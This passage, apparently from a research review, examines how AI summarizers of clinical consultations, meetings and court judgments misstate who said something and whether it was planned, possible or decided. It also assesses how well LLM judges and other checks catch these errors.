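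In this study, a status error would count as a factual inaccuracy if it contradicted the recording. One note told the patient to contact a service that was going to contact the patient, so the plan was right but assigned to the wrong person. The study gives no separate rate for such errors. It also could not test for confusion between patients and relatives, because each recording had only two actors, one playing the clinician and one playing the patient.

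Uncertainty may make a consultation harder to summarize. The rash consultation, where the clinician was unsure of the diagnosis and wanted more tests, had a median of five errors per note. The headache consultation, with a clear diagnosis and plan, had a median of zero. But the consultations also differed in vocabulary and density of information, and most of the errors were omissions. The prostate consultation is a more direct warning, because four of the seven scribes suggested a diagnosis that the clinician had not, typically benign enlargement.

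An older study, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), used nearly the same three categories and also had none for status. Omissions accounted for 86.3% of errors, additions for 10.5% and incorrect facts for 3.2%.

Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for medical summarization studies, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread arises because some rates are per sentence and others are per summary. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences in the GPT-4 notes were in a different note, 42% of those notes would be affected, the same share as in the emergency summaries. A rate of 1.47% per sentence and a rate of 42% per summary can therefore describe similar performance.

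### Equal totals, different errors

In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) directly graded the times their system gave to events when it turned discharge summaries into timelines. Gemini 2.5 Pro split 52 discharge summaries, from patients with at least one psychiatric diagnosis, into 15,891 events and gave each a time label. Most labels give a date or date range. The label "pre-admission" has no date and covers facts that came before the hospital stay or continued through it, such as past illnesses, age, and medication taken at home.

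Human annotators, guided by two psychiatric clinicians, checked every event, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as an LLM judge. The humans found 608 time errors and the judge found 602, so a reader comparing the totals would conclude that the judge could replace the humans.

The human reviewers and the judge found different errors. In 175 cases, the reviewers decided that Gemini 2.5 Pro had dated a standing or pre-admission fact as though it belonged to the hospital stay. Of these, 151 concerned medications and 24 concerned demographics. The judge reported no timing error in 169 of the 175 cases.

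The totals matched because of how they add up:

human total = errors both found + errors only the humans found

judge total = errors both found + errors only the judge found

The judge and the humans count the same total whenever the number of errors found only by the judge equals the number found only by the humans, even if the kinds of error differ. Only the judge flagged about 200 of the errors it counted, and 136 of those concerned the endpoints of date ranges or dates that were too vague. That leaves roughly 400 errors that both found and 200 that only the humans found, most of them pre-admission cases. By subtraction, the judge caught about nine in ten of the other errors but only about one in 30 of the pre-admission cases.

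The usual agreement statistics also looked good. Gwet's AC1, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.971 for time because the humans and the judge agreed on the thousands of correctly labeled events. Measuring the share of each type of error that the judge caught would have revealed the gap in its error detection.

Not all the missed cases matter. An admission date attached to a patient's age and sex will mislead nobody. An admission date attached to a home medication is more serious, because a later reader may think the hospital started the drug and that someone should decide whether to stop it. Even this error is partly a matter of convention, since a patient who takes a drug at home is usually also taking it on the day of admission.

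The annotators had separate error codes for lost uncertainty, lost conditions ("if"), reversed negation and findings moved to another person. These are close to the assertion labels of older clinical systems. Zhang and colleagues do not give a count for each code, but they report only 21 errors other than errors of time, or 0.13% of events. They say about half of the changes in meaning turned uncertainty into fact or added unsupported detail to a medication. Their example of lost uncertainty is a question mark that became "possible", which barely changes the meaning. The low rate is encouraging, but the model was prompted to extract only what was in the note and to keep its tense and negations, so a model writing freely might do worse.

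In the system's last stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a summary from each corrected timeline. The judge flagged 262 errors in the 52 summaries, and a human reviewer upheld 39. One summary accounted for 100 of the flags, and only five of those were right. The judge still ranked the summaries by number of errors much as the reviewer did (rank correlation 0.77), so it could help decide which ones a clinician should read first. But the 39 includes only errors the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure what the judge missed.

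### Checking a summary against the whole record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compares a summary with all of a patient's notes. It works much like FActScore, but it splits both the notes and the summary into either sentences or atomic claims, and gives an LLM judge up to 50 relevant facts for each statement. The judge labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". Status errors fall under "not supported", along with all other contradictions and partly supported statements, so this study gives no separate rate for them either.

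The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients, and three clinicians labeled each statement. On summaries written by Llama 3.1 70B, the model VeriFact also used as its judge, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. This comparison favors VeriFact somewhat, because a consensus label varies less than one clinician's opinion. The clinicians also agreed mainly about supported statements, and their agreement fell to between 31% and 34% where at least one of them had chosen "not supported".

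VeriFact is particularly weak at handling time. It gives the judge the date of each note, but arranging the facts by date worked no better than ranking them by relevance. Chung and colleagues infer that the judge was insensitive to order and dates, but the result could also mean that few statements in the test depended on dates. A more basic problem is that VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, including old mistakes that a later note corrects. If a summary wrongly says that a patient still takes warfarin, a note written before the patient stopped can count as support.

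The splitting step may also hide uncertainty. Clinicians often write plans as commands and doubts as questions, such as "Start heparin" or "Blood clot?" A checker can't mark these as true or false, which is partly why 19.8% of the sentences from human-written summaries were unusable. When a language model rewrote the same summaries as atomic claims, the unusable share fell to 0.4%. That makes checking easier, but a model that turns "Blood clot?" into "The patient has a blood clot" has introduced a status error before the check begins. The study did not measure how often this happened.

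At least one set of clinician labels has a separate category for time errors. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce hallucinations in discharge instructions. Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in the output of Llama 3.1 8B, including three unsupported times and eight contradictions of the source. After the most successful training method, 15 remained, including one unsupported time and eight contradictions. The numbers are small, but the training seems to have reduced unsupported additions without reducing contradictions, and many status errors are contradictions. The labels have no category for how firm a finding is or whom it concerns.

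### What clinicians report about scribes

Feedback from daily use is better evidence of attribution errors, because real patients bring companions. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analyzed comments that doctors in a large US hospital system made about notes from the scribe Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. After removing comments unrelated to safety, they grouped the remaining 390 by topic.

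One group of 37 comments (9.5%) concerned misattribution. Doctors complained that the scribe assigned statements to the wrong person, confused who was in the room, or mixed up the histories of patients and their caregivers. The group also included incorrect past diagnoses, so some of the 37 were not attribution errors. In a separate survey covering several brands of scribe, doctors mentioned that the scribes used inconsistent verb tenses and had trouble recognizing speakers when several people attended a visit.

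The 9.5% is a share of complaints, not of notes. The doctors used the scribe in 50,123 visits but commented on only 467, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments. Many doctors probably fix a wrong name or tense without reporting it, so the data show that these errors occur in practice but not how often.

### When a status error does harm

A status error matters if it would lead the next clinician or the patient to act differently. The same wording change can be trivial in one note and dangerous in another, as these invented examples show.

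| Change | Probably harmless | Could change care |
|---|---|---|
| Past became current | A cold from last month | A blood thinner the patient has stopped taking |
| Planned became done | "Gave diet leaflet" | "Gave antibiotic" |
| Possible became confirmed | "Has a cold" | "Allergic to penicillin" |
| Relative's became patient's | A daughter's hay fever | A daughter's reaction to an anesthetic |

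The harm from a status error also depends on its direction. In the emergency study, GPT-4 reported booked appointments as advice to book them, which might lead a patient to make an unnecessary phone call. The opposite error, reporting advice to book an appointment as a booked appointment, could mean that nobody books one.

One emergency physician scored the severity of GPT-4's errors in the 100 summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the average was 0.57. Inaccuracies, the category with most of the status errors, had the highest average of the three types at 0.70, but none reached 4, the threshold for permanent harm. The highest score, a 6, went to a hallucination. The hospital had removed part of a note to protect the patient's privacy, and GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", although the patient had a migraine.

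That average seems much milder than Asgari and colleagues' finding that 44% of hallucinations were major. This may be partly because a wrong statement can change a patient's treatment without causing lasting injury. The two sets of errors also differed, since many of the hallucinations in the emergency summaries were guesses at deleted text or routine advice about when to return.

Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate each scribe error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Factual inaccuracies received a 4 or more in 17.6% of cases and hallucinations in 18.8%, compared with 5.3% of omissions. Omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the severe errors. To keep a few dangerous errors from disappearing among many small ones, the researchers also calculated an exponential score from the average rating w:

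impact = e^w − e

An error rated 2 (negligible) scores 4.67 and an error rated 4 (serious) scores 51.9. One serious error therefore counts as much as about 11 negligible ones, compared with two on a linear scale.

None of these scores includes the chance that someone will notice the error in time. That chance may be low for status errors, because the disease, drug and test names all belong in the patient's record. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts an engineering method, failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), to clinical text written by AI. The method lists the ways something can fail and ranks them by their consequences, and often also by how frequent and detectable they are. Such analysis is still rare. An earlier review, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, found that only one of 30 medical summarization studies examined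 the risk to patients.

### Errors in notes written by clinicians

Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes, and the outdated statements that mislead chart summarizers are often ones a doctor copied forward. An earlier study of the same collection of mock consultations, cited by Asgari and colleagues, found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In Asgari and colleagues' own study, one of the best prompts produced three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note.

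Those figures favor GPT-4, but different people graded the two sets of notes. The researchers were also developing a product, and they refined their prompts on the same 25 transcripts they used for the reported results. Prompts refined this way will probably do worse on new conversations.

Another comparison favored the doctors. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), clinicians rated notes used when a patient passes from one team to another. On a five-point scale, physicians' notes averaged 4.90 for correctness, compared with 4.52 for the model's, and 4.50 for patient safety, compared with 4.06. The model is now old, and neither comparison counted status errors separately, so it is unclear whether current models make more of them than doctors do.

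Grading both kinds of summary against the chart would not settle the question, because clinicians know things that aren't in it. In the VeriFact study, the doctors who wrote the original summaries had talked to the patient and could read other departments' notes that the researchers did not have. A doctor who writes that a patient stopped taking warfarin last week may have learned it at the bedside. A checker limited to the chart would mark that statement as unsupported but accept a model's outdated claim that the patient still takes warfarin.

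## Meeting summaries that confuse speakers and decisions

Meetings make it easy for a summarizer to name the wrong person or report a suggestion as a decision. A meeting may involve eight colleagues who share a vocabulary, interrupt one another and agree by saying "yeah", whereas a medical visit usually involves two or three people with clearly different roles.

### Where a wrong name comes from

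Software typically turns a meeting into a summary in four steps. Speech recognition transcribes the words. Diarization determines which voice produced each stretch of the recording and labels that stretch "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. Speaker identification matches those labels to names, often by comparing each voice with a short sample. A language model then summarizes the labeled transcript.

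Suppose the summary of the supplier meeting reads, "Ben thinks the cost estimate is too low," but it was Chloe who said so. The software may have put Ben's name on Chloe's words in the transcript, or the transcript may have named Chloe correctly and the summarizer changed the name. Checking the summary against the transcript catches the error only in the second case.

| Name on the remark in the transcript | Name in the summary | Check against the transcript | Check against the recording |
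|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (wrong) | Ben | passes | fails |
| Chloe (right) | Ben | fails | fails |
| Ben (wrong) | Chloe | fails | passes |

The case in the last row could occur if Ana replied, "Why do you think so, Chloe?" and the model used her question to work out who had spoken. Someone checking the summary against the transcript would then flag the name even though it is correct. Whether the summary is faithful therefore depends on whether the transcript or the recording counts as its source.

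### Errors in labeling speech

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews two competitions, CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, in which nine teams transcribed conversations recorded with distant microphones, including dinner parties, interviews and office meetings. Counting the speakers correctly was crucial because later steps depend on the count. If the count is too low, the software merges two people, so Ben's remark about Contoso and Chloe's about the cost estimate might both be attributed to "speaker 2". The software can also count too many speakers and split one person into two. One team's CHiME-7 system, which had been tuned to four-person dinner parties, detected too many people in two-person interviews.

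Speech recognizers also merge different speakers' turns when people reply quickly. He, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, give an example from the public AMI Meeting Corpus. One person offered to explain something, another said "Yeah", a third asked about annotating code, and the first person answered. Google's speech recognizer transcribed all this as a single turn, and the diarization software assigned it to the person who had said only "Yeah".

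On 16 AMI meetings, this setup gave about 22% of the speaking time to the wrong person. He and colleagues reduced the figure to about 10% by combining three changes:

- The software splits a turn where the voice seems to change.
- Participants watch a running summary and correct wrong names.
- The system keeps the corrected speech as a new sample of that person's voice.

Splitting turns alone reduced the error to about 17%. Corrections without splitting or new voice samples had no measurable benefit, probably because relabeling a merged turn to correct the attribution of one person's words misattributes someone else's.

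These results are optimistic because GPT-4o played the participants and compared each running summary with the true transcript, which real participants would not have. Even so, only 78.9% of its corrections were accurate when the researchers checked eight other meetings. In a small trial, three of the researchers made 13 spoken corrections. The corrections took a median of 18.5 seconds, and the software recognized only nine of them as corrections.

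### Summaries of scrambled transcripts

Wrong speaker labels barely affect the usual scores for summary quality. Cornell and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarize office meetings, averaging six minutes each, from the CHiME-8 systems' transcripts. They prompted the model to state who said what. GPT-4o graded each summary against the correct transcript for consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency.

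The researchers measured transcript quality with an error rate that counts each word credited to the wrong speaker as two errors, one for the word missing from the right speaker and one for the word added to the wrong speaker, so the rate can exceed 100%. The best system had an error rate of about 11%, but summaries from systems with rates above 50% scored roughly as well as its summaries.

The researchers also deliberately damaged correct transcripts by deleting half the words at random, assigning every utterance to a random speaker, or doing both. Assigning random speakers alone raised the error rate to 114%, but the researchers report a clear drop in summary scores only for the two versions with deleted words.

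Cornell and colleagues interpret the steady scores partly as evidence that language models recover well from transcription errors. That is plausible for misheard words, which a model can often infer from context, but much less so for randomly assigned speakers. If a transcript attributes one of Chloe's remarks to "speaker 5" and her next to "speaker 2", a model is unlikely to work out which label is hers. The summaries must have either named many wrong people or avoided naming anyone, and the grader hardly penalized them for it.

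Across the real systems, consistency scores did tend to fall as error rates rose (correlation -0.54). But in preliminary tests without the instruction to name speakers, the summaries were too generic for any score to reflect transcription errors.

### Wrong names from a correct transcript

A summarizer can also attribute statements to the wrong person when every speaker label is correct. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives an early example. The written chats and transcribed conversations it examined already had speaker labels, so diarization could not have caused the errors. In one conversation, Person 2 says, "Please call me or send e-mail." The summary has Person 1 telling Person 2 to get in touch, which swaps their roles.

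About 23% of the summaries by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 contained at least one inconsistency. BART, an older and smaller model, made errors about who or what a word refers to, but only 5% of these credited information or a statement to the wrong source. Most of the rest were unclear or wrong pronouns. For GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B together, 58% of such errors credited the wrong source. The newer models wrote more fluently, but a wrong name in a fluent sentence is harder to notice than an unclear pronoun.

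Both kinds of wrong name can occur together. He and colleagues found that GPT-4o made subtle mistakes even when summarizing a correct transcript, and a participant who relies on the summary may then change a correct speaker label to a wrong one. A company that wants fewer wrong names has to find out whether its errors start in the transcript or the summary, because better microphones won't stop a summarizer from swapping names, and a language model working from a transcript has no audio to check the speaker labels against.

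### How a group makes a decision

A suggestion becomes a decision when other people accept it, so a summarizer has to read several turns together. In *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue* (2008), Fernández, Frampton and colleagues labeled decisions in 17 AMI meetings by the role each utterance played. The table applies their four roles to one of their examples, about powering a device with kinetic energy, and to the supplier meeting.

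| Role | Design meeting | Supplier meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Issue: raises the question | "Are we going to have a backup?" | Implied: who will replace Northwind? |
| Proposal: suggests an answer | "maybe we could just go for the kinetic energy" | "If the audit goes badly, we might move to Contoso." |
| Restatement: confirms the answer | "Okay, fully kinetic energy." | None |
| Agreement: accepts it | "Yeah", "Okay", "Good" | None |

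Every decision the researchers labeled had an issue, a proposal and at least one agreement, while restatements were optional. Strictly, their scheme labels a proposal only if the group adopts it, so Ben's remark would get no label. Annotators can apply this rule because they know how the discussion ends. A summarizer also has to read past "we might move to Contoso" and notice that nobody accepted the idea.

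Signs of agreement are short and ambiguous. In the design meeting, one "Yeah" follows the proposal, but another follows a remark about selling points. The survey *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (2022) gives an invented example in which a designer suggests colors for a cover, two colleagues approve, and the project manager says, "OK. Let's go with that." No single line contains the decision, because the manager's same words might have adopted a different idea if the colleagues had argued for one.

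Agreements made up about half of the decision-related utterances in the 17 meetings, but Fernández and colleagues thought they were unlikely to appear in an extractive summary. They compared their labels with those of an earlier team, which had started from the utterances in such summaries. That team had marked about 32% of the utterances that stated the adopted decision, but only about 1.5% of the agreements.

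Leaving out the agreements is normally sensible. A good summary of the design meeting records that the team chose kinetic energy and omits every "yeah". But a model that has learned to turn proposals into outcomes and drop the replies may also report that the team in the supplier meeting will move to Contoso. Neither summary includes the replies, so a reader can't tell that nobody in the supplier meeting agreed to the move.

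Early software for finding decisions had a similar weakness. Bui and Peters (2010), in *Decision detection using hierarchical graphical models*, describe a 2009 program that marked a decision discussion wherever it found an issue followed by a proposal or restatement. It did not require an agreement, so mistaking Ben's remark for an adopted proposal would have been enough for it to mark one. Their own model raised the F1 score from 0.55 to 0.80 on the same 17 meetings. It found 96% of the half-minute windows that contained a decision discussion, but about three in ten of the windows it marked contained none. It also relied on manual transcripts and hand-labeled features, which an ordinary meeting tool wouldn't have.

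People find the task hard too. Fernández and colleagues' annotators were fairly consistent with each other (kappa 0.63 to 0.73), but least consistent about which utterances expressed agreement. Only 12% of the utterances they marked had also been marked by the earlier team, partly because the two teams disagreed about where the groups had made decisions. A missing "yeah" is a reason to doubt that a group decided something, but it isn't proof, because in some workplaces silence counts as consent or a manager decides alone.

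### Speech reported as fact

A summary can also drop the speaker and present a remark as fact. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) call this viewpoint distortion. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and two trained annotators checked each summary for each type of error. The conversations were typed and labeled "Human" and "Assistant", so the model only had to distinguish two speakers.

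Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8% of the summaries. For example, a summary might read, "The assistant began looking up a recipe," when the only evidence is that the assistant said it was doing so. The error was most common at the start of a summary, often because the person began by explaining why they wanted help and the summary repeated the explanation as fact.

Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Ramnath and colleagues argue that speakers can be wrong about the world or about what they have done, and that a summary should not spread their mistakes. If a customer tells a bank, "I paid on Friday", a note saying "The customer paid on Friday" could settle a dispute before the bank has investigated it. But they call the error subjective, accept it where little is at stake, and leave it out of their hallucination count. They note that Gao and Wan's 2022 study of dialogue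 summaries did not treat it as an error.

There is a good case for the lenient view, because readers of minutes know that they record what people said, and adding "Ana said" to every sentence would make them tedious. The definition in DIAL-SUMMER would cover even "The team used Northwind until March", which nobody at the meeting would dispute. The 20.8% therefore probably includes harmless cases, as does the rate of claim laundering in news summaries.

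Four LLM judges then checked for each type of error, using a prompt that included a definition and examples. The table gives their balanced accuracy on whole summaries. This is the average of two percentages: the share of faulty summaries they caught and the share of sound ones they passed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
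| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

The last row matters most for status errors. DIAL-SUMMER has no category for tense or firmness, so a change from "might" to "will" would probably count as changed meaning, along with exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements. All four judges were close to chance on the changed-meaning category. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges accepted changes that the study's fairly strict annotators did not.

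Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on viewpoint distortion, at 76.1%, when the researchers scored single sentences. False alarms may explain the difference, because one flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole summary. The summaries averaged just over four sentences, and a judge that correctly passes 90% of sound sentences would pass all four sentences of a sound summary about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). All these figures come from short conversations between two parties, and newer models have since replaced the judges.

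### Searching for failures with MeetingProbe

MeetingProbe covers real meetings with more speakers, but it tests answers to questions instead of summaries. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, built it at Microsoft from 20 transcripts of design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. Because most answers from a good model are right, they designed a search that looks for the questions most likely to make it fail. Each round works like this:

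1. A planning model chooses which skills to test, such as remembering who said what. It sees the results of earlier rounds but not the transcript.
2. Another model reads the transcript and writes questions that a participant might naturally ask.
3. A filter removes questions that the transcript can't answer or that sound like an exam.
4. The assistant being tested answers the rest.
5. An evaluator called MARC grades each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. A grade of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

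The search runs for 20 rounds of up to ten questions per transcript. To avoid asking only about skills that have already produced failures, it gives each skill d a score:

score(d) = μ + √(ln N ÷ k)

μ is the skill's failure rate so far, with half credit for near misses, N is the total number of questions asked, and k is the number that tested this skill. Suppose 100 questions have been asked, and two skills each have a failure rate of 25%. A skill tested four times scores 0.25 + 1.07 = 1.32, while one tested 40 times scores 0.25 + 0.34 = 0.59, so the search favors the skill with fewer tests.

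In a comparison on five transcripts, the full search found failures in 7.1% of answers, and in 2.9% when it chose skills at random. Most of the gain came from the planning model. Removing the scoring formula lowered the rate by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

The table shows the failure rates for the three OpenAI models.

| Meetings | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
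| Product design (6) | 7.0% | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| Research (6) | 5.8% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| Parliamentary (8) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| All 20 | 5.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |

These rates don't measure everyday failure, because the search targeted hard questions. Even the 2.9% from random skills is a poor guide to ordinary use, since those questions also came from a system built to test the assistant. The comparisons between models and between meetings are more useful. All three models failed least often on the parliamentary sessions, where members take formal turns, while designers change the subject and finish each other's sentences.

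### How good the evaluator is

The failure rates also depend on MARC, which uses GPT-5.2. To test MARC, Khairy and colleagues collected 90 answers about six meetings that they had not used to develop it. A third of the answers were good, a third came from a weak model, and a third contained deliberate faults. Three Claude Sonnet 4 judges set the expected grades, which the researchers audited. MARC found 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it flagged were failures, giving an F1 of 0.83.

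That is a respectable score, but it mainly measures agreement with another language model. The test set also contained far more bad answers than the search did. When nearly all answers are right, even a few false alarms can make up a large share of the answers flagged as failures.

In another test, GPT-5.2 inserted one error into each of 239 good answers. MARC caught 93 of 95 swapped speakers and all 12 timing errors, but only 44 of 56 changed numbers. The result for swapped speakers suggests that an LLM judge can check names well when it has the whole transcript and a suitable rubric. But the inserted errors flatly contradict the transcript, and natural errors can be subtler. None of the five kinds of inserted error turned a possibility into a decision, so whether MARC can catch that change is untested.

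### Eight kinds of failure

A language model sorted the 1,049 failures into eight categories, which it had also helped to create. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What the answer does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | Treats vague words as a definite claim | Chloe says "That's a bit much", and the answer says she rejected Contoso's price | 27.3% |
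| Unjustified quantification | Invents a number or claims a list is complete | "The team compared all four suppliers." | 16.9% |
| Speaker misattribution | Gives a statement, proposal or objection to the wrong person | "Ben thinks the cost estimate is too low." | 16.0% |
| Overstated decision finality | Presents a tentative or open discussion as settled | "The team decided to move to Contoso." | 13.4% |
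| Fabricated action item | Invents a task, its owner or its deadline from general discussion | "Ben will get a quote from Contoso by Friday." | 10.4% |
| False temporal precedence | Gets the order of events or speakers wrong | "Chloe raised the cost before Ben mentioned Contoso." | 8.6% |
| Mischaracterized intent | Gives someone the wrong reason | "Ben suggested Contoso because it is cheaper." | 4.0% |
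| Unsupported participant list | Names or counts participants without evidence | "All three speakers discussed the audit." | 3.3% |

Speaker misattribution and overstated decisions together made up 29.5% of the failures. The true share of status and attribution errors is probably higher, because many overconfident paraphrases presumably make a statement firmer, although others, like the example in the table, also change its content. The categories also overlap. "Ben will get a quote from Contoso" both invents a task and implies that the team has decided something, so a person might classify it differently from the model.

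The mix of failures differed between models. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Failure | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 19 | 47 | 102 |
| Overstated decision finality | 15 | 61 | 65 |
| Fabricated action item | 28 | 29 | 52 |
| All failures | 177 | 349 | 523 |

Each model answered roughly 3,400 questions, judging by its failure count and rate, so the counts are comparable. GPT-5.2-chat made far fewer errors about speakers and decisions than GPT-4.1, but it invented about as many action items. The numbers are small, and the search adapted its questions to each model, so this could be partly luck. Still, a generally stronger model may be no less likely to invent tasks, perhaps because a helpful assistant is expected to list next steps.

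It is hard to know how these results carry over to summaries. A question such as "What did the team decide about suppliers?" assumes that there was a decision, and might lead a model to report one even if there was none. A summarizer isn't asked such questions, but a template with a "Decisions" heading could have the same effect. A summarizer can also leave out a confusing exchange that it would have to explain if asked about it directly.

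### Tasks assigned to the wrong person

Action items combine both problems, because a correct one needs a real commitment and the right name. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often newer systems name the right person. The researchers, from the transcription company Otter.ai, used language models to invent 160 organizations and their meetings, emails and slides, and synthetic voices to read the meetings aloud. Because the researchers had created every task and its owner, they could check each name exactly.

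They tested two systems on 238 of the meetings, first with only the audio and then with extra material, including voice samples, lists of names, emails and notes from earlier meetings. In the OpenAI system, GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries and action items from another model's transcript. The system's accuracy at naming a task's owner rose from 48.5% to 69.0% with the extra material. The accuracy of a system built from Gemini 3 models rose from 6.9% to 63.0%. The two systems' scores aren't directly comparable, because the OpenAI system got partial credit for part of a name and the Gemini system did not.

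In one case, the OpenAI system assigned a task to "Bevan" when it had only the audio, to "Devin" when it also had its own notes from earlier meetings, and to the right person, Devon Ashby, when it had everything. Part of the improvement comes from giving the summarizer names it had never seen, which it could not have learned by reading the transcript better. But even with voice samples and a list of names, both systems got roughly a third of the task owners wrong.

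Those rates may not hold for real meetings. The synthetic voices sound somewhat like people reading aloud, and the emails and slides contain no typing errors. When people compared short transcript excerpts, they picked out the synthetic one 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the comparison did not cover the audio.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the OpenAI system's summaries for faithfulness on a five-point scale. The average rose only from 3.10 to 3.40 with the extra material. The judge graded whole summaries, so correcting a name in one action item might not raise the score much. But the average coherence grade rose by almost the same amount, from 4.60 to 4.91, although knowing that "Bevan" is really Devon Ashby does little to make a summary more coherent. Someone choosing a meeting tool by its faithfulness score could easily miss that it assigns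 tasks to the wrong people.

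## Legal summaries that confuse voices and superseded terms

A court judgment contains many statements that the court doesn't endorse. Before giving their own answer, judges describe what each party argued, what the lower court ruled and what earlier courts decided. If a summary repeats a party's argument without saying who made it, readers may mistake a losing argument for the law. Summaries of contracts can also present superseded terms as current. For example, the original lease stays in the file after an amendment changes the rent, and a model can copy the old figure accurately without mentioning that it was replaced.

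### The voices in a judgment

In common-law systems, such as those of the United States and most of Canada, an appeal judgment can contain the views of the parties, the lower court, the majority of the judges, any judges who disagree, and earlier courts. Lower courts must follow the holding, which is the majority's answer to the legal question that decided the case. They don't have to follow a losing argument, a reversed ruling, a dissent or the majority's side remarks.

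This invented paragraph contains all of those voices:

> The tenant argues that a landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict. The trial judge agreed. In *Dale v. Morton*, we held that accepting late rent can have that effect. But the parties to this lease agreed that it would not, and we enforce their agreement. We allow the landlord's appeal. Justice Lin would dismiss it, because a landlord cannot take the money and evict the tenant anyway.

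Suppose a model summarizes the case as "A landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict." The model copied the first sentence word for word except for "The tenant argues that", and without those words the sentence reads as the court's holding. A tenant who relied on it might keep paying late and lose the apartment.

The mistake is easier to miss because four of the paragraph's six sentences favor the tenant to some degree, although the landlord won. A split-and-verify check might also accept the claim, because the judgment includes both the same words and the trial judge's agreement with them.

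A reader also can't tell from an argument's wording whether it is law. If the majority had written, "We accept the tenant's argument," the same 12 words would have been an accurate summary.

### Labeling each sentence by its role

Rhetorical role labeling tags each sentence of a judgment by its function, much as clinical assertion labels tag each condition by its status. *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals, uses seven labels that Bhattacharya and colleagues defined in 2019. They are facts, ruling by lower court, argument, statute, precedent, ratio of the decision (the reasoning behind the holding) and ruling by present court. The table applies these labels to the invented paragraph.

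| Sentence | Whose view | Label | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant argues… | the tenant's | argument | no |
| The trial judge agreed. | the lower court's | ruling by lower court | no |
| In *Dale v. Morton*… | an earlier court's | precedent | yes, where no agreement overrides it |
| But the parties to this lease agreed… | the majority's | ratio of the decision | yes |
| We allow the landlord's appeal. | the majority's | ruling by present court | decides this case only |
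| Justice Lin would dismiss it… | a dissenting judge's | no suitable label | no |

A labeler limited to this list might call Justice Lin's sentence "ratio of the decision" because it gives a legal reason, which would present the dissent as binding. The single "argument" label also covers both parties, so it can't be used to detect a summary that attributes the tenant's argument to the landlord.

Other collections divide judgments differently. *LegalSeg* (2025), also for Indian judgments, includes a label for the legal issue. *HKJudge* (2026) has 26 labels in four groups: fact, inference, result and other. *It Depends on the Task* (2026) reconsiders how to segment Dutch decisions. Scores on these label sets are therefore hard to compare with one another.

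Systems that assign these labels usually consider the order of the sentences. "The landlord gave up the right to evict" could be an argument, a lower court's ruling or a holding, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding sentences. *MARRO* (2025) describes a common design in which a neural network reads the sentences in both directions and a final layer chooses the most plausible sequence of labels. This design improved on older systems that used handcrafted features, and the best recent versions combine it with specialized representations of the text.

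The training collections can be small, though. *MARRO* mentions one with 50 judgments from the Indian Supreme Court and another with 150 documents. Judges elsewhere may signal a party's argument in ways those collections don't contain.

Only a few sentences in a judgment state the holding, so overall accuracy barely reflects how well they are labelled, as with rare clinical labels. *HKJudge* also reports macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally.

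The labels could check a summary in four steps:

1. Label every sentence in the judgment.
2. For each summary sentence, find the sentences in the judgment that support it.
3. Note whose view the summary presents, treating a statement with no name as the court's.
4. Flag any statement presented as the court's that only an argument, a lower-court ruling or a dissent supports.

The check would flag "A landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict" and pass "The tenant argued that a landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict." It would wrongly flag an argument that the court later accepted, unless the software linked "We accept the tenant's argument" to the sentence stating that argument.

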